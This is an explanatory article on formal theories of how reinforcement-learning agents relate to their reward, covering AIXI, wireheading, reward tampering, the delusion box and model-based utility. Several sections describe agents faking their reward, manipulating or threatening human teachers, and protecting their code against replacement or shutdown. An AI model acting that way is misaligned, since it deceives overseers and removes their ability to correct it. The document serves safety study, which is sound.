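# How reinforcement-learning agents model their own reward: formal accounts of reward channels, other agents' rewards and tampering

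## What it means for an agent to receive reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of a number called reward. The designer uses reward to represent a task. For example, a designer who wants a clean office makes the reward high when the office is clean, and the agent learns which actions get it clean. This works only as well as the process that sets the reward based on the state of the office. Theories of such agents differ on what it means to receive reward, and the answer affects whether an agent would gain by interfering with that process.

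*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate several ways the arrangement can fail. Suppose a camera on a shelf photographs the floor at every step. A scoring program outputs 1 if it finds no stains in the picture and 0 if it finds any, and a radio link sends the number to the robot. The camera, scoring program and link together form the reward channel, the whole path by which an evaluation of the world becomes a number that the agent receives. That number is the observed reward. The true reward is the number the designer would assign to what actually happened on the floor.

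### States, observations and the sum of rewards

At each time step the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that gathers much of the theory of general reinforcement-learning agents, defines it by four items: a finite set of states $s$, a finite set of actions $a$, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the rewards $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the robot, a state might list its position and the location of every stain.

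The robot does not see all of that, because its sensors show only one stretch of corridor. A partially observed Markov decision process covers this case: the state stays hidden, and the agent gets an observation whose probability depends on the state. Most of these models still assume that the agent observes its reward exactly, even though the robot has to guess where the stains are. Amodei and colleagues point out that real tasks seldom work this way, because the agent can confirm the state of the world only through imperfect perception. In principle, one can always write a reward function on actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but that function often involves long and complicated dependencies over time, so designers settle for a proxy such as the number of stains in view.

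An agent that grabbed the largest reward at each single step would often end up with less overall. The standard aim is therefore the discounted return,

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, and everything after the first 22 steps makes up less than a tenth of it. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, and the value of a policy is the return that one should expect from following it.

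### AIXI

A short list of states suits a board game better than it suits the world. The more general approach drops the states and lets the agent's choice depend on its whole history, the sequence of actions and percepts so far. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known agent of this kind. It is a universal agent: an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its history and picks the action with the highest expected value. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the model through a series of papers to his book of 2005. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the rule for the action in cycle $k$, which in slightly changed notation is

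$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the action in cycle $i$, and $e_i$ is the percept that follows it, which consists of an observation $o_i$ and a reward $r_i$. The agent plans up to cycle $m$, where Hutter cuts off the sum instead of discounting. Each $q$ is a computer program that could be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.

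The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs that output exactly the percepts $e_1 \dots e_m$ when given the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit of length halves its weight, and simpler explanations count for more. The bracket holds the total reward from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come, and each maximum picks the best action once the agent has seen them. The $\arg\max$ returns the action that scores highest. The formula needs no separate learning rule, because the early part of the sequence is the actual history and any program that contradicts it drops out of the sum.

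Suppose only two programs still fit the robot's history, a 10-bit one in which the last stain is in the kitchen and a 12-bit one in which it is in the hall. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so AIXI treats the kitchen as 80% likely. Two cycles remain, the robot can mop one room in each, and the camera gives a reward of 1 for each cycle that ends with a clean floor. Starting with the kitchen has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, since a 0 after the first cycle rules out the kitchen program and the robot then mops the hall. Starting with the hall has an expected total of 1.2.

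No computer can run AIXI, because the sum over programs is uncomputable. Hutter described a version limited to programs of length $l$ and time $t$ per cycle, whose computation time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$. He also argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, a claim that Leike and Hutter (2015) challenged in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which is formally a choice of universal Turing machine, and they showed that some choices can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They conclude that the measure of intelligence behind the claim is entirely subjective. AIXI is still useful as an exact definition of maximising expected reward under given beliefs.

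### Where the reward comes from

Textbooks treat the computation of reward as part of the environment. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, do so because the agent cannot change that computation arbitrarily. The study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* add that the reward computation defines the task, so it must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The agent may still know exactly how the computation works, much as a person can understand Rubik's cube completely and still fail to solve it. Hutter has reward pass only from the environment to the agent because people will eventually be that environment, and they want to dictate what counts as good.

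The convention is convenient, but it does not show the reward channel separately. In Hutter's formal model, the agent and the environment are two machines that exchange symbols over shared tapes, and each has a work tape that the other cannot access. The environment writes a reward and an observation, and the agent reads them. The office, the lens, the scoring program and the radio link are all part of the environment machine, and the rule for choosing actions has no separate symbol for any of them.

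An agent may be able to alter its reward even when the reward is computed outside it. The robot's actions change the environment, and the camera sits on a shelf in that environment. The textbook "must" is a requirement for the designer, and the mathematics does not enforce it. Amodei and colleagues observe that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, depends on some sensor or set of transistors, which an agent with a broad enough range of actions could in principle alter.

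Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like AIXI "dualistic". Such an agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels, like a person playing a video game with a screen and a controller. A robot in an office is an embedded agent because it is part of the environment it acts on. This difference affects what an agent can know about its reward. AIXI's hypotheses can describe the lens and the radio link in full detail, since these are computable parts of the world. But no hypothesis can contain AIXI itself, because every hypothesis is a computable program and AIXI is not. This limit also matters when two such agents can read each other's rewards.

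### Three senses of receiving reward

Suppose the robot has mopped the floor and the scoring program has output a 1. Whether the robot has received reward depends on what "receiving reward" means.

For AIXI, receiving reward means observing a number in its percept. This adds an entry to its history but doesn't change the rule it uses to choose actions. The number matters because that rule ranks actions by the sum of the rewards AIXI expects to observe in future.

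In policy-gradient training, a common family of methods, receiving reward means that the agent's parameters change. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into probabilities of actions, and a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$ fixes its behaviour. After the robot has acted, a training program changes those numbers. In the simplest version the change is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

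where $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ on observation $o$, $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more probable, $G$ is the return that followed the action, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. A high return makes the action more likely next time, and a return of 0 leaves its probability alone. The return enters the training program's formula but need not be among the policy's inputs, so the network may never see its score. Aslanides defines an agent as a policy together with a learning algorithm that maps histories to policies. On that definition the agent does receive the reward, while the part that chooses the actions may not.

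The update rule does not determine what the trained policy aims at. The policy may mop simply because training strengthened mopping, with no representation of reward anywhere in the network. Or it may have learned to predict what scores well and to act on that prediction.

The designer cares about a third thing, which is whether the floor is clean. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which the reward process outputs and the agent takes as input, from the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer wants done. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes objects into a goal area on a grid, and the intended reward is the number of diamonds in that area minus the number of rocks, regardless of what number the agent receives.

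The three senses coincide in ordinary operation, so one word has served for all of them, but small changes to the robot's situation make them differ.

| What happens | A 1 appears in the percept | The parameters change | The floor is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot mops during training and can read its score | yes | yes | yes |
| The robot mops during training, but its policy takes in only pictures | no | yes | yes |
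| The robot mops after training has ended and can still read its score | yes | no | yes |
| The robot mops, but the radio link is down and no score gets through | no | no | yes |
| The robot hangs a photograph of a clean floor before the lens during training | yes | yes | no |

The photograph is the troublesome case because it produces the same percept and update as real mopping, so neither the robot's inputs nor the training record shows that anything went wrong. The update also makes the robot more likely to hang up the photograph again. The failed radio link is the opposite case, in which the robot did the job but nothing in it records that.

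### Wireheading, tampering and hacking

Reward hacking is the broadest term for getting high observed reward in a way the designer did not intend. A robot that pushes dirt under a rug hacks its reward even though the lens, scoring program and link all work as built. A robot rewarded for each stain it removes also hacks its reward if it spills coffee in order to mop it up.

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward: the reward function, its inputs or the feedback that trains it. The robot might rewrite the scoring program so that it always outputs 1. If the office staff label pictures to teach the program what a stain looks like, the robot might mislead them. Wireheading is a narrower term for raising the observed reward by taking over the channel or sensor that delivers it, so it doesn't include misleading the staff. The robot wireheads when it uses the photograph,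 and would also do so if it used a transmitter to send a stream of 1s to its own receiver.

Authors use the term "wireheading" differently. Everitt and colleagues apply it to tampering with the source code or output of the reward function, and they classify the photograph as tampering with the function's input. Amodei and colleagues use it only for physical interference with the reward's implementation, and treat reward hacking as a generalisation of it. The boundaries between these categories are also unclear. Covering a stain with a rug and covering the lens with a cloth both keep the stain out of the picture, but the designer assumed that the lens would be uncovered. In Everitt and colleagues' account, tampering with the reward function breaks a condition under which the designer expected the implemented function to match the intended one, so whether an act is tampering depends partly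 on what the designer assumed.

The word wireheading recalls the rat experiments in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (Olds and Milner, 1954). *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, describes how Olds put a rat with an implanted electrode in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into its brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received the current, and tests followed in a Skinner box, a chamber for experiments on learned behaviour. Everitt and colleagues list the work as a real case of tampering, in which the rats took to pressing a button for the current and even forgot to eat and sleep. The current reinforced their behaviour as food normally would, without any food being given.

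In the 2003 text, and again in his 2005 book, Hutter remarked that a clever enough artificial agent rewarded by people could get more reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening its "teachers". If a caretaker who types in the score replaced the camera, the robot would have a reason to deceive or frighten the caretaker. Hutter thought the problem was not specific to AIXI and would arise with any intelligence superior to humans. He added that where there are no people to manipulate, AIXI may hack directly into its reward feedback, but will probably resist doing so because the hack is unlikely to help its long-term survival. He compared this to most people staying away from hard drugs.

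That reassurance is weaker than the warning, because AIXI values survival only as a means to further reward. The comparison with drugs therefore holds only where tampering cuts off later reward. Hutter had in mind rewards that serve survival, but a reward based on a camera's count of stains does not. A robot that has put a photograph in front of the lens can still charge its battery. Whether it does better to tamper then depends on how much reward it gives up to reach the lens and how heavily it discounts later reward. Suppose that honest mopping brings an average reward of 0.5 per step, and that reaching the lens takes five steps without reward, after which the robot receives 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, tampering is worth about 5.9 and mopping 5. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the figures are about 1.6 and 2.5, so the robot does better to keep mopping. The delusion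 box, a thought experiment from 2011, removes the delay by letting the agent rewrite its inputs directly.

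## The delusion box: agents that can rewrite their own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an agent like AIXI would do if it could edit its inputs just before receiving them. They used the term "delusion box" for any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its inputs from the environment. A photograph hung in front of the lens is a crude delusion box, because it shows one fixed picture and the robot has to reach the shelf first. In the formal version, the agent can choose any edit at every step, without penalty.

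The environment has two parts. The inner environment is the world as usually understood, and at step $t$ it produces an observation $o^e_t$. The box sits between the inner environment and the agent. It applies a function $d_t$ that turns any observation into another, so that the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

"Observation" here means the whole percept, including the reward if there is one. The agent writes the function $d_t$, a program, as part of its action, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $a^e_t$ is the half that acts on the inner environment. For the cleaning robot, each command would contain a movement of the mop and a few lines of code for a chip between the radio receiver and the program that picks its actions. The box starts with the identity function, which leaves everything unchanged, and the inner environment has no access to the code. The agent has to discover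 that its actions have two halves, and $P(DB)$ is its current belief that a box exists. Everitt and Hutter later reused $d$ as a "self-delusion function" in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

### Four things to maximise

Ring and Orseau compared four universal agents that share one rule for valuing a history $h$:

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha), \qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

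The utility $u(h)$ scores the history up to its latest observation, and the horizon function $w$ sets how much each score counts, depending on how far in the future it is. The probability $\rho$ represents the agent's beliefs about its environment. If $\rho$ is AIXI's prior, which favors short programs, and $u$ is the reward, the agent is AIXI. The four agents differ only in $u$ and $w$.

| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Steps that count |
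|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | every step up to a fixed horizon $m$, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the one step where the observations satisfy a goal, otherwise 0 | every step, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted its latest input, otherwise 0 | every step up to $m$, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | only the step $m$ steps ahead |

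In the last utility, $-\rho(h)$, the term $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all programs consistent with the history. Each observation that contradicts some of those programs reduces $\rho(h)$, so an agent that maximises $-\rho(h)$ looks for observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can.

### How sure the reward agent has to be

If a box exists, the reward agent can program it to output 1 at every step, and no policy can do better than that. But the agent may be wrong about the box. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that it expects from honest work in a world with a box. Sending code to the box then brings at least $P(DB) \cdot 1$ per step, on the pessimistic assumption that it brings nothing if there is no box. Ignoring the box brings at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)) \cdot 1$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays the maximum. The agent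 therefore uses the box once

$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

For an agent that gets no reward without the box ($\bar r = 0$), the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 for $\bar r = 0.5$ and to 0.91 for $\bar r = 0.9$. An agent with a higher $\bar r$ needs more certainty because it has less to gain. If the box exists, using it adds only $1 - \bar r$ per step, while a mistaken belief loses the agent 1 in the worst case. The odds that the box exists must therefore exceed $1/(1 - \bar r)$, which is 1 to 1 at $\bar r = 0$, 2 to 1 at 0.5 and 10 to 1 at 0.9.

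These figures are upper limits. Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" the threshold, so it may well start earlier. Suppose the robot can mop and send code in the same step, code sent to a missing chip does no harm, and mopping yields a reward of $\bar r$ in either kind of world. If $\bar r$ is below 1, sending the code as well raises the expected reward for any belief above zero that the chip is present.

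The argument also assumes that the agent has already explored enough to raise $P(DB)$ as high as needed, which a universal agent may fail to do. In a simulation by Aslanides, an agent started with a strong belief that the squares next to it were traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It stayed in its corner, losing 1 point per step, and never tested the belief. An agent that started with a similarly strong belief that the box was harmful might never find out what it does.

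Ring and Orseau presented their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", with proofs where they could give them. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) judged the arguments for using the box to be mathematical in form but not complete proofs. He also pointed out that these arguments don't depend on AIXI's preference for short programs, since $\rho$ can be any probability over histories.

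### Agents that blind themselves

The goal agent uses the box on much weaker evidence. Its goal is a condition on observations. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies it, and let $l$ be the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal without the box. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so faking the string is worth at least $P(DB) \cdot 2^{-n}$ and really reaching the goal is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box whenever $P(DB) > 2^{\,n-l}$, and may use it at a lower probability. If one picture of a clean floor satisfies the robot's goal and real cleaning takes five steps, this threshold is 1/16, or about 6%. If cleaning takes ten steps, it falls to about 0.2%.

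The box attracts the prediction agent because it makes the future easy to predict. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the weight of the environments not yet ruled out, so the agent makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it has learned an environment $q$. Learning that there is a box takes fewer errors than learning everything else about the world. Suppose the environments with a box have a combined prior weight of $2^{-10}$, and the true environment, in all its detail, has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent then needs about 10 errors to become convinced that the box exists and about 1,000 to learn the rest. Once convinced, it programs the box to output an easily predicted sequence, such as endless zeros, and predicts every symbol correctly.

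The prediction agent and the goal agent lose their information about the world when they use the delusion box, because their utilities depend on the whole observation and they have to overwrite the camera picture. The reward agent's observation is a pair, $o_t = \langle \tilde o_t, r_t \rangle$, where $\tilde o_t$ carries information about the world and $r_t$ is the reward. The code it sends to the box can set $r_t$ to 1 and leave $\tilde o_t$ unchanged. A robot with such a box still sees every stain and every person in the corridor, although the stains no longer affect its score. Ring and Orseau compared this with human drug use and noted that the reward agent, unlike the human, keeps its capacity to reason and take in information. They thought the other two agents, which blind themselves, resemble people more closely.

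### Why knowledge is harder to fake

The knowledge agent gains little from a box that it programs itself. Suppose that eight equally weighted programs still fit the robot's history and differ only in what lies behind the kitchen door. Under all eight, the box outputs whatever the robot told it to output, so $\rho(h)$ does not change. If the robot opens the door and looks, only one program still fits, and $\rho(h)$ drops to an eighth of its previous value. In general, code sent to the box cannot push $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of all environments that contain a box, while observation without the box can push it towards the much smaller weight of the true environment. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that the agent cannot introduce new knowledge into the environment because it already knows what it would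 introduce. He thought, but was not certain, that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility with this property.

Ring and Orseau made this argument for the optimal, non-learning version of the agent, and claimed only that it "will not consistently use the delusion box". This version predicts with full knowledge of the true environment but still scores its history by $\rho$, so it seeks the observations that would most surprise an agent without that knowledge. Ring and Orseau expected the learning agent to approach the same behaviour over time, and their discussion treats the result as covering that agent too. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau partly filled the gap between the two versions by proving that a knowledge-seeking agent becomes optimal in the long run for a class of horizon functions.

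Orseau told Muehlhauser that this proof covers only deterministic environments. In a world with chance events, the agent mistakes noise for information and "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which he conceded one could call self-delusion. Each toss of a fair coin, for example, halves the probability of the history, so $-\rho(h)$ increases even though the agent learns nothing it can use. Hibbard observed in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the agent's resistance to the delusion box depends on the code in the box being unable to generate random observations. If the code can generate them, the agent can use the box to supply itself with unlimited noise.

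Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) corrected the definition in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. The agent gives a percept $e$ the probability $\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e)$, a weighted average over the environments $\nu$ it considers possible. As Aslanides, Leike and Hutter explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), the weights $w_\nu$ express the agent's uncertainty about which environment is real, while the factors $\nu(e)$ express chance within each environment. The corrected agent's utility is its information gain, the drop in entropy, or spread, of the weights alone. Tossing a coin it knows to be fair gives it no utility, because the weights don't change.

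Aslanides compared this agent with two that look for improbable percepts, in a 10 × 10 maze with a single dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. With a model that treated each square independently, the repaired agent had explored nearly 99% of the maze on average after 200 steps. The agent with utility $-\xi(e)$ had explored 87%, and the one with utility $-\log \xi(e)$ 73%. The last figure is low partly because $-\log \xi(e)$ has no upper limit, which the planner handled badly. With a model that allowed for only one dispenser, both agents that look for improbable percepts found it and stayed on it for the rest of the run, because its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left.

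Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, nobody can set such an agent a task. For example, a robot of this kind would inspect the stains in a building but have no reason to remove them.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, nothing could change the agents' programs. In the second stage of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast external machine runs whatever code is there. The agent's action gains a third part, a proposal for its next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. The agent is now mortal in the sense that a change to its code can leave it unable to pursue its utility.

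For comparison, they defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is the original code and 0 otherwise. This agent benefits from understanding its surroundings, but only up to a point. Suppose an environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes action 0, then restores it on the next. Once the agent considers this pattern likely enough, it will never take action 0 again, so it will never learn if the action later becomes harmless.

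Ring and Orseau then showed that the optimal reward agent can turn into exactly this survival agent. They considered a special case with two conditions:

- The agent's program is always either the original or a "simpleton" that takes the same action forever and sets the box to output a reward of 0.
- Information about the true reward also reaches the agent in the part of the observation that it leaves alone, so falsifying its reward costs it no knowledge of the world.

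The optimal agent sets the box to output 1 while its original code runs. When the simpleton runs, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact. This is also the survival agent's utility, and the two agents have the same horizon, so their optimal behaviour is the same. Over 100 steps, the robot collects a total reward of 100 if nobody touches its program and 30 if the office staff replace it after step 30. The staff's intentions affect this total but the state of the floor doesn't, and the robot can still see what the staff are doing.

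Hutter had expected AIXI to resist hacking its reward because the hack would not help it survive in the long term. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the agent doesn't have to choose between hacking its reward and surviving, because using the box takes no resources and leaves its observations unchanged. The agent falsifies its reward and then spends its remaining effort on staying as it is.

The equivalence depends on what replaces the agent. The original agent counts future reward in its plans even if a different program is running when the reward arrives. If the replacement also set the box to output 1, the sum would stay at 100 and the robot would have no reason to protect its own code. Ring and Orseau say that their special case "bears a more general meaning" and that the result holds under reasonable circumstances. The zero-reward condition is fairly natural for an office robot, since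 staff who replaced its program would probably disconnect the chip as well. Like the result on knowledge-seeking, this one concerns the optimal agent, and Ring and Orseau considered it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way.

The other agents fare differently once they are mortal. The prediction agent also has to stay intact to keep its easy predictions, but it faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it must look at the world to avoid danger, and looking brings prediction errors. The goal agent might first find a safe state, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box, or it might pursue the goal without the box if that is safe enough. The knowledge agent also protects its code, since it must be able to choose good actions to learn. But it gains nothing from survival alone, so it does not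 reduce to a survival agent.

Bengio and colleagues made a related argument about trained systems in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Training aims to maximise the sum of all future rewards, so the optimal policy for an agent that can tamper includes preventing people from switching off its computer or ending the tampering. Even the possibility of tampering later would give the agent a reason to preserve itself and to deceive. This holds for a policy that maximises future reward, but training by reward does not guarantee such a policy.

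### Small-scale tests

AIXIjs, the browser software that Aslanides wrote to run small approximations of universal agents, includes a wireheading demonstration. The agent moves around a maze in search of a dispenser. Stepping on one blue tile replaces every later reward with the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$. The agent, which planned six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile came within that range, then went straight to it. After that, every action earned the same reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

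The demonstration confirms that a planner with these rewards picks the tile, as the agent's definition implies. It leaves out the harder part of Ring and Orseau's argument, because the agent knows the layout of the maze in advance, apart from the dispenser, and doesn't have to discover that tampering is possible. The agent also can't choose its delusion, since the tile makes one fixed change. Unlike in the delusion box, tampering here takes time to reach, and the agent's short planning horizon makes it ignore an opportunity that is too far away.

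In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) extended the software to other kinds of tampering. They started from a diagram whose arrows show what influences what, and asked which parts of itself an agent could alter. Altering a part benefits the agent only if that part influences the reward, which gives six cases.

| What the agent alters | What the cleaning robot might do | When it can pay |
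|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | write a 1 over each score as it arrives | always |
| The reward function | rewrite the scoring program to output 1 for any floor | always |
| The observation | replace each picture with one of a clean floor | if the reward depends on observations |
| The observation function | change the camera software so that every scene comes out clean | if the reward depends on observations |
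| The belief | edit its memory to record that the floor is clean | if the reward depends on beliefs |
| The belief-update rule | rewrite its learning routine so that any picture counts as evidence of a clean floor | if the reward depends on beliefs |

In Ring and Orseau's delusion box, the reward agent changes its reward signal, while the goal and prediction agents change their observations. Majha and colleagues built a blue tile for each of the first four rows, reusing Aslanides's original for the reward signal, and ran the agents in square mazes between 7 and 20 tiles wide. In the two observation experiments, the tile made every location look as if it held gold, the most rewarding sight. The agents stepped on the tile in all four versions, but they sometimes missed the opportunity when computing power was limited, and they took it consistently only when the planning horizon was long enough.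 These are toy worlds with the opportunity to tamper built in. In 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* still described empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited, citing this work among others.

Majha and colleagues also proposed a definition of the agents at risk. They call an agent dualistic if its actions affect only the state of the world outside it, and partially embedded if its actions can also reach its rewards, observations or beliefs. For an environment $q$, let $\Pi_D(q)$ be the set of policies for the dualistic agent and $\Pi_P(q)$ the set for the partially embedded one. A partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

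$$\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$$

in every environment where neither set contains all possible policies. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common, so that it always wireheads. The authors did not know how to tell the two kinds of agent apart reliably. Their abstract describes vulnerable agents as ones that choose to behave differently from dualistic agents, but the formal definition never says that the sets contain only policies an agent would choose. Read literally, it could count an agent as vulnerable merely because it has access to its own parts. They also accepted that the definition may cover welcome behaviour, such as a robot that improves its own camera software and so collects better data.

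The experiments left out the last two rows of the table, in which an agent changes its own beliefs. Those rows matter for Hibbard's proposed solution to the delusion box, which computes utility from a learned model of the world instead of from observations. Majha and colleagues objected that an agent able to edit its memory might store whichever belief gives the highest utility. Whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates the edit before making it.

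## Hibbard's agents: utility from a world-model, and a model of one's own values

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should use its observations to infer a model of its environment, then compute utility from variables in that model rather than from the observations themselves. A cleaning robot designed this way would compute utility from the number of stains on the modelled floor and use its camera picture only as evidence of that number.

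The agent first chooses a program $q$ as its model. After a history $h_m$ it takes

$$\lambda(h_m) := \arg\max_q P(h_m \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|}$$

where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits and $P(h_m \mid q)$ is the probability that the program produces the observations in $h_m$ in response to the actions. AIXI averages over all the programs that fit, while this agent keeps only the most probable one. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, allows only finite programs that may draw random numbers but whose loops all have a preset length. This makes the model computable, though very expensive.

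Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. For the observations 1, 0, 1, its $P(h \mid q)$ is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program three bits longer that predicts all three observations with certainty would have an eighth of the prior weight, so it would score 0.125 on the same scale, slightly less than the first program. If the next observation is a 1 and the longer program predicts that too, its score stays at 0.125 while the first program's falls to 0.102.

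The designer supplies a procedure that finds the relevant variables inside the chosen program. The history rarely settles their values, so the agent averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a sequence of internal states consistent with the history, and $u_q(h,z)$ is the utility if those states were the real ones.

### A world with one hidden bit

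*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* contains an example small enough to check by hand. The environment holds a bit $s$, which keeps its value for four steps and is then reset by a fair coin toss. At every step the agent sets three switches: $a$ is its prediction of the next value of $s$, $b$ turns a delusion box on or off, and $c$ is what the box displays. The agent observes $s$ when $b$ is off and $c$ when $b$ is on. Its utility is 1 when its last prediction equals "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

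If an agent took that phrase to mean its raw observation, it could turn the box on, make it display whatever the agent had just predicted, and score 1 at every step. Honest prediction earns an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 per step, because the agent can be sure of $s$ on only three steps in four and has to guess on the fourth.

The model-based agent compares its prediction with $s$ itself, which the box does not affect. If it keeps the box on, it cannot see how the coin landed, so it is right only half the time and gets 0.5, compared with 0.875 without the box.

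For this to work, the agent must discover that $s$ exists. It begins with a temporary training utility and explores until its model is accurate. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off, the observation returns to its earlier value, so something other than the observation must be storing that value. The agent then adopts its final utility function, and the designer's phrase refers to $s$ in the learned model.

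The comparison is with an agent that leaves the box on permanently, but an agent that has learned the four-step cycle could leave it on for three steps of each cycle, look only after the coin toss, and still score 0.875. Such an agent avoids the box only when using it would deprive it of information it needs. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard concedes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment gains nothing from further observation. He answers that the real universe is stochastic, so agents can never predict it perfectly and have to keep observing it.

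The proposal also relies on a good model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replied that an agent with a bad model faces simpler dangers than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That is true, but it doesn't tell the designer how to find the right variable in a model that was learned rather than written. The one-bit world has an obvious candidate for "the environment variable that is observed", but a learned model of an office may have no single variable for stains.

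### Judging the future with present values

In the same note, Hibbard explained why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. His world-model predicts that the drug would stop him valuing his health and his family, and he values them now. This explanation combines a model of the world with a rule of judging changes to oneself by one's current values.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, designed agents that follow this rule. He objected that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a goal that people share. His observation-utility agent has its own utility function $U$ instead of receiving reward from outside. It predicts the complete histories $h$ that might follow each action and picks the action with the highest average $U(h)$.

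Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, explained the difference by imagining a box that calculates utility. A reinforcement learner predicts the box's output and tries to raise it, so it gains by rigging the box. An observation-utility agent uses the current box to score each possible future, including futures in which somebody has rigged the box, so rigging it doesn't raise a future's score. Demski thought this dealt with the easy part of the problem. The hard part comes when designers cannot write down the utility function because it depends on what people want.

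The same rule answers Majha and colleagues' objection that a model-based agent might edit its own memory. Suppose the robot considers storing a false belief that the floor is clean. Its present model predicts that it would then stop mopping, and its present utility function scores the remaining stains low. The robot has a reason to make the edit only if it scores the future using the beliefs it would have afterwards.

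A fixed utility function does not by itself protect an agent from the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has one and still uses the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* attributes this to the agent's utility depending only on its observations. A function of the whole history of observations and actions can give a low score to a picture of a clean floor if the robot has just programmed the box to show it. A model-based utility function does this automatically, because the model uses the robot's actions to explain what it sees.

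Dewey also let the agent be unsure of its utility function. Such a value learner has a pool of candidates $u$ and a rule $P(u \mid h)$ for how strongly a history supports each one, and it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

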